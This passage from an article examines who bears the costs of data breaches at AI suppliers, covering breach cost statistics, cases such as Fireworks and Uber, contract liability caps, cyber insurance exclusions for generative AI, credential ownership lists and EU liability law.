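IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025.

| Activity | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Detecting and investigating the breach | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | $1.38 million |
| Response afterwards, such as help for customers and legal work | $1.20 million |
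| Notifying people and regulators | $0.39 million |

Thirteen percent of the organisations, or about 78, reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of these lacked proper access controls for AI. The study did not compare them with similar organisations that had avoided a breach, so the 97% figure does not prove that access controls prevent breaches, though people often quote it as proof. It would be strong evidence if only half of all companies lacked such controls, but no evidence if 97% did.

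The average also leaves out breaches of more than roughly 113,000 records, so it would probably exclude Uber's. The figures are based on estimates by staff at the breached organizations, who know what the investigators charged better than they know how many customers left. The breaches in the study also happened before almost all of the cases from 2025 and 2026.

The companies in those cases have published very little about what they spent on investigators and repairs. The time engineers spend replacing credentials instead of building other things does not appear on any invoice.

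An organisation whose model access is stolen can also be billed for the attacker's usage. Greig cites Google's investigators, who saw fraudulent charges reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Whether the victim has to pay depends largely on the provider's terms and goodwill.

#### Lost customers and withdrawn features

Suppliers can lose customers after a breach even if no court finds them at fault. Notion and Cursor both moved work away from Fireworks, and OpenAI dropped Mixpanel completely. Notion also disabled its own product, Insights, which some customers may have been paying for.

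Investors seem to have been more forgiving. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal reported on 10 November that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. The talks may have begun before investors knew how far the breaches had spread, and they could fail. Still, a company growing this fast can lose two well-known customers and remain attractive to investors, which weakens the idea that the market will punish careless suppliers.

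#### Trade secrets

The loss from a stolen model is hard to price because the owner still has the model, and the loss depends on what the thief does with it. A criminal who uses a stolen adapter to write spam costs its owner little, but a competitor with the same file may save a year of work. Training cost is a poor guide to the loss, since an expensive model may be obsolete within months.

A company whose trade secrets are stolen can sue a competitor that uses them, if it can identify that competitor. American and European law protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that left its model weights in a storage bucket open to the internet could lose the lawsuit. Cursor lost archived source code, but the attacker needed several stolen credentials to reach it, so Cursor should find it easier to show that it took reasonable steps.

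#### Lawsuits

Komorski's case is a proposed class action, meaning he wants to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The complaint, filed in federal court in California on 17 November, names only Fireworks as a defendant and alleges that it did not use safeguards suited to such sensitive data.

One likely reason the drivers left Uber out of the suit, even though it collected the licences, built the storage and had alerts that failed, is that its contracts with them generally send disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions. Fireworks probably has no contract with the drivers, so they can sue it as a group, but they will have to persuade the court that a supplier owes a duty of care to people it never dealt with.

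### Contracts and insurance

Baker McKenzie advises companies to shift risk to their vendors by contract. A large customer can ask for prompt notice of breaches, a right to inspect the vendor and payment for losses. Small customers mostly accept the vendor's standard terms, which often cap its liability at about a year's fees.

Suppose the furniture shop pays an AI supplier $60,000 a year. The supplier loses the shop's customer records in a breach that costs the shop $1 million. The contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. The shop's cyber insurance pays up to $500,000 for breaches at suppliers, after the shop has paid the first $100,000 itself.

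| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supplier | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $500,000 |
| Shop | $440,000 |

The supplier pays 6% of the loss it caused. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is common. Even a generous contract may not help if a breach reaches thousands of customers at once, since all of them would claim against the same company. Insurers have a similar worry, that one supplier's failure could lead to claims on thousands of policies, so they have good reason to set lower limits on losses that begin at a supplier.

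AI has also made insurance cover less certain. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If an attacker changed the shop's chatbot and a customer was injured following its dangerous advice on assembling a wardrobe, an insurer that had adopted such a clause might refuse to pay. A separate cyber policy would normally cover the theft of the licence data. No model produced anything in that theft, but an insurer with a broadly worded exclusion could argue that it arose from the use of AI. A company should ask about both situations before it buys cover.

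#### Promises about retention

Cornelißen quotes Notion's admission on its help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", although Notion says its contract barred this. He sensibly concludes that zero data retention is a contractual promise, not a technical barrier. Notion may be able to recover money for a breach of contract, but that can't bring the chats back.

Notion had made its own promise of "zero data retention" to its largest customers, but Cornelißen points out that it covered only requests to model providers, not chat history or Insights, for which Notion has to store data. A customer who relied on the phrase would have had to read two companies' exceptions to learn what was stored. The breach also exposed data from a programme in which customers had volunteered material for training experiments.

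### What a security certificate leaves out

Customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's assessment of its security controls. The accountant might check whether the supplier reviews changes to its software and removes former employees' accounts. These checks are worthwhile, and a supplier that can't pass them is a poor choice.

But the report covers the system the supplier has described, over a stated period. It does not normally list the keys customers have given the supplier or what each key gives access to. At Uber, the stolen data was in storage Uber had built for Fireworks. An accountant could have found every control at Fireworks in order without learning that the storage contained licences.

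David makes the same objection to certificates and asks instead what an AI vendor holds and what else it can reach. The vendor can say what it holds, but usually only the customer can work out what else the vendor can reach. To do this, the customer has to follow each key through its own systems and search whatever the key opens for more credentials.

Notion has announced an audit of its critical suppliers, and OpenAI expanded its supplier reviews after the Mixpanel theft. In a useful audit, the auditor would choose one real credential, find every place the supplier stores it, and then try using it from an unapproved address.

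### Who looks after each credential

In May, the LiteLLM team noted that a leaked key needed cancelling, but the key still worked in October. Everyone could assume that someone else had cancelled it. A company can avoid this by making one named person responsible for each credential, with a deputy to cover holidays and a new owner when that person leaves.

The company also needs a list of its AI suppliers, including tools that employees connected themselves. Vercel's list would have needed to include Context.ai, even though Vercel had no contract with it. Free tools don't appear in expense claims, so the company should also check which apps employees have authorised in their work accounts.

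Two entries in the furniture shop's list might look like this:

| Credential | Owner | What it opens | Where it works | Last cut-off test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage key given to a model-training company | Head of data | Chat logs from the past 90 days | The supplier's four addresses | 20 minutes to cancel |
| Token held by the sales chatbot's vendor | Sales manager | Every support case | Anywhere | Never tested |

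The second credential deserves attention first because it opens more data and works from any computer, and because nobody knows what would break if the shop cancelled it. A test means cancelling the credential at a quiet hour, timing how long that takes and seeing which features fail. Staff should also check that the old credential has stopped working, because removing it from the shop's settings may leave it valid at the service that issued it.

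Directors can ask three questions instead of reviewing the whole list: how many supplier-held credentials give access to customer data, how many of those work from any network, and how long the slowest takes to cancel. Directors of organisations covered by NIS2 have a personal reason to ask, because it requires management to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and managers can be held liable for failures.

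Uber cut off Fireworks on the day it heard, so a faster cut-off would have come a few hours sooner at most. It needed an earlier warning or an alert that fired. A contract can help a customer get an earlier warning by requiring the supplier to report a suspected theft of credentials within 24 hours, even if the supplier does not yet know whose data the thief has read.

### Should suppliers carry more of the liability?

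The best argument for placing more liability on suppliers is that they can prevent many losses at once. If Fireworks stores secrets more securely, all its customers benefit, whereas each customer can protect only itself. Customers also can't see inside a supplier's systems, so they have trouble choosing a safer supplier or paying more for better security. When a contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the supplier has too little reason to spend money preventing losses that fall on others.

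The argument for leaving liability with deployers, the companies that use AI services in their own products, is that they decide what to share. Uber knew whether a bucket contained driver's licences, which Fireworks may not have known, and Uber could have restricted the networks from which the key worked. A supplier that had to insure against the most sensitive data any customer might upload would charge everyone for it, even customers who send nothing private. Heavy liability could also drive out small suppliers and leave a few large ones holding even more keys. It also fits badly with free software such as LiteLLM, whose users often pay nothing.

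European law already divides liability for personal data between the companies involved. Under the GDPR, a processor is liable if it breaks its own duties or ignores the controller's instructions. A person who suffers damage can claim the full amount from any company that shares responsibility for it, without having to work out whose key the attacker used. The companies then divide the cost between themselves.

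The EU's new product liability directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover a business's losses, and it would do little for a driver whose licence was copied but not destroyed.

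The GDPR's approach seems the fairest for cases like these. Drivers should be able to claim from Uber, which collected their licences, without having to investigate its suppliers. Uber should then be able to recover a share from Fireworks based on how each handled the key. A liability limit of one year's fees should not apply where the supplier failed to guard credentials entrusted to it. Uber would still pay for its own silent alerts, and Fireworks would have a financial reason to hold fewer keys, which would protect customers better than compensation after a theft.
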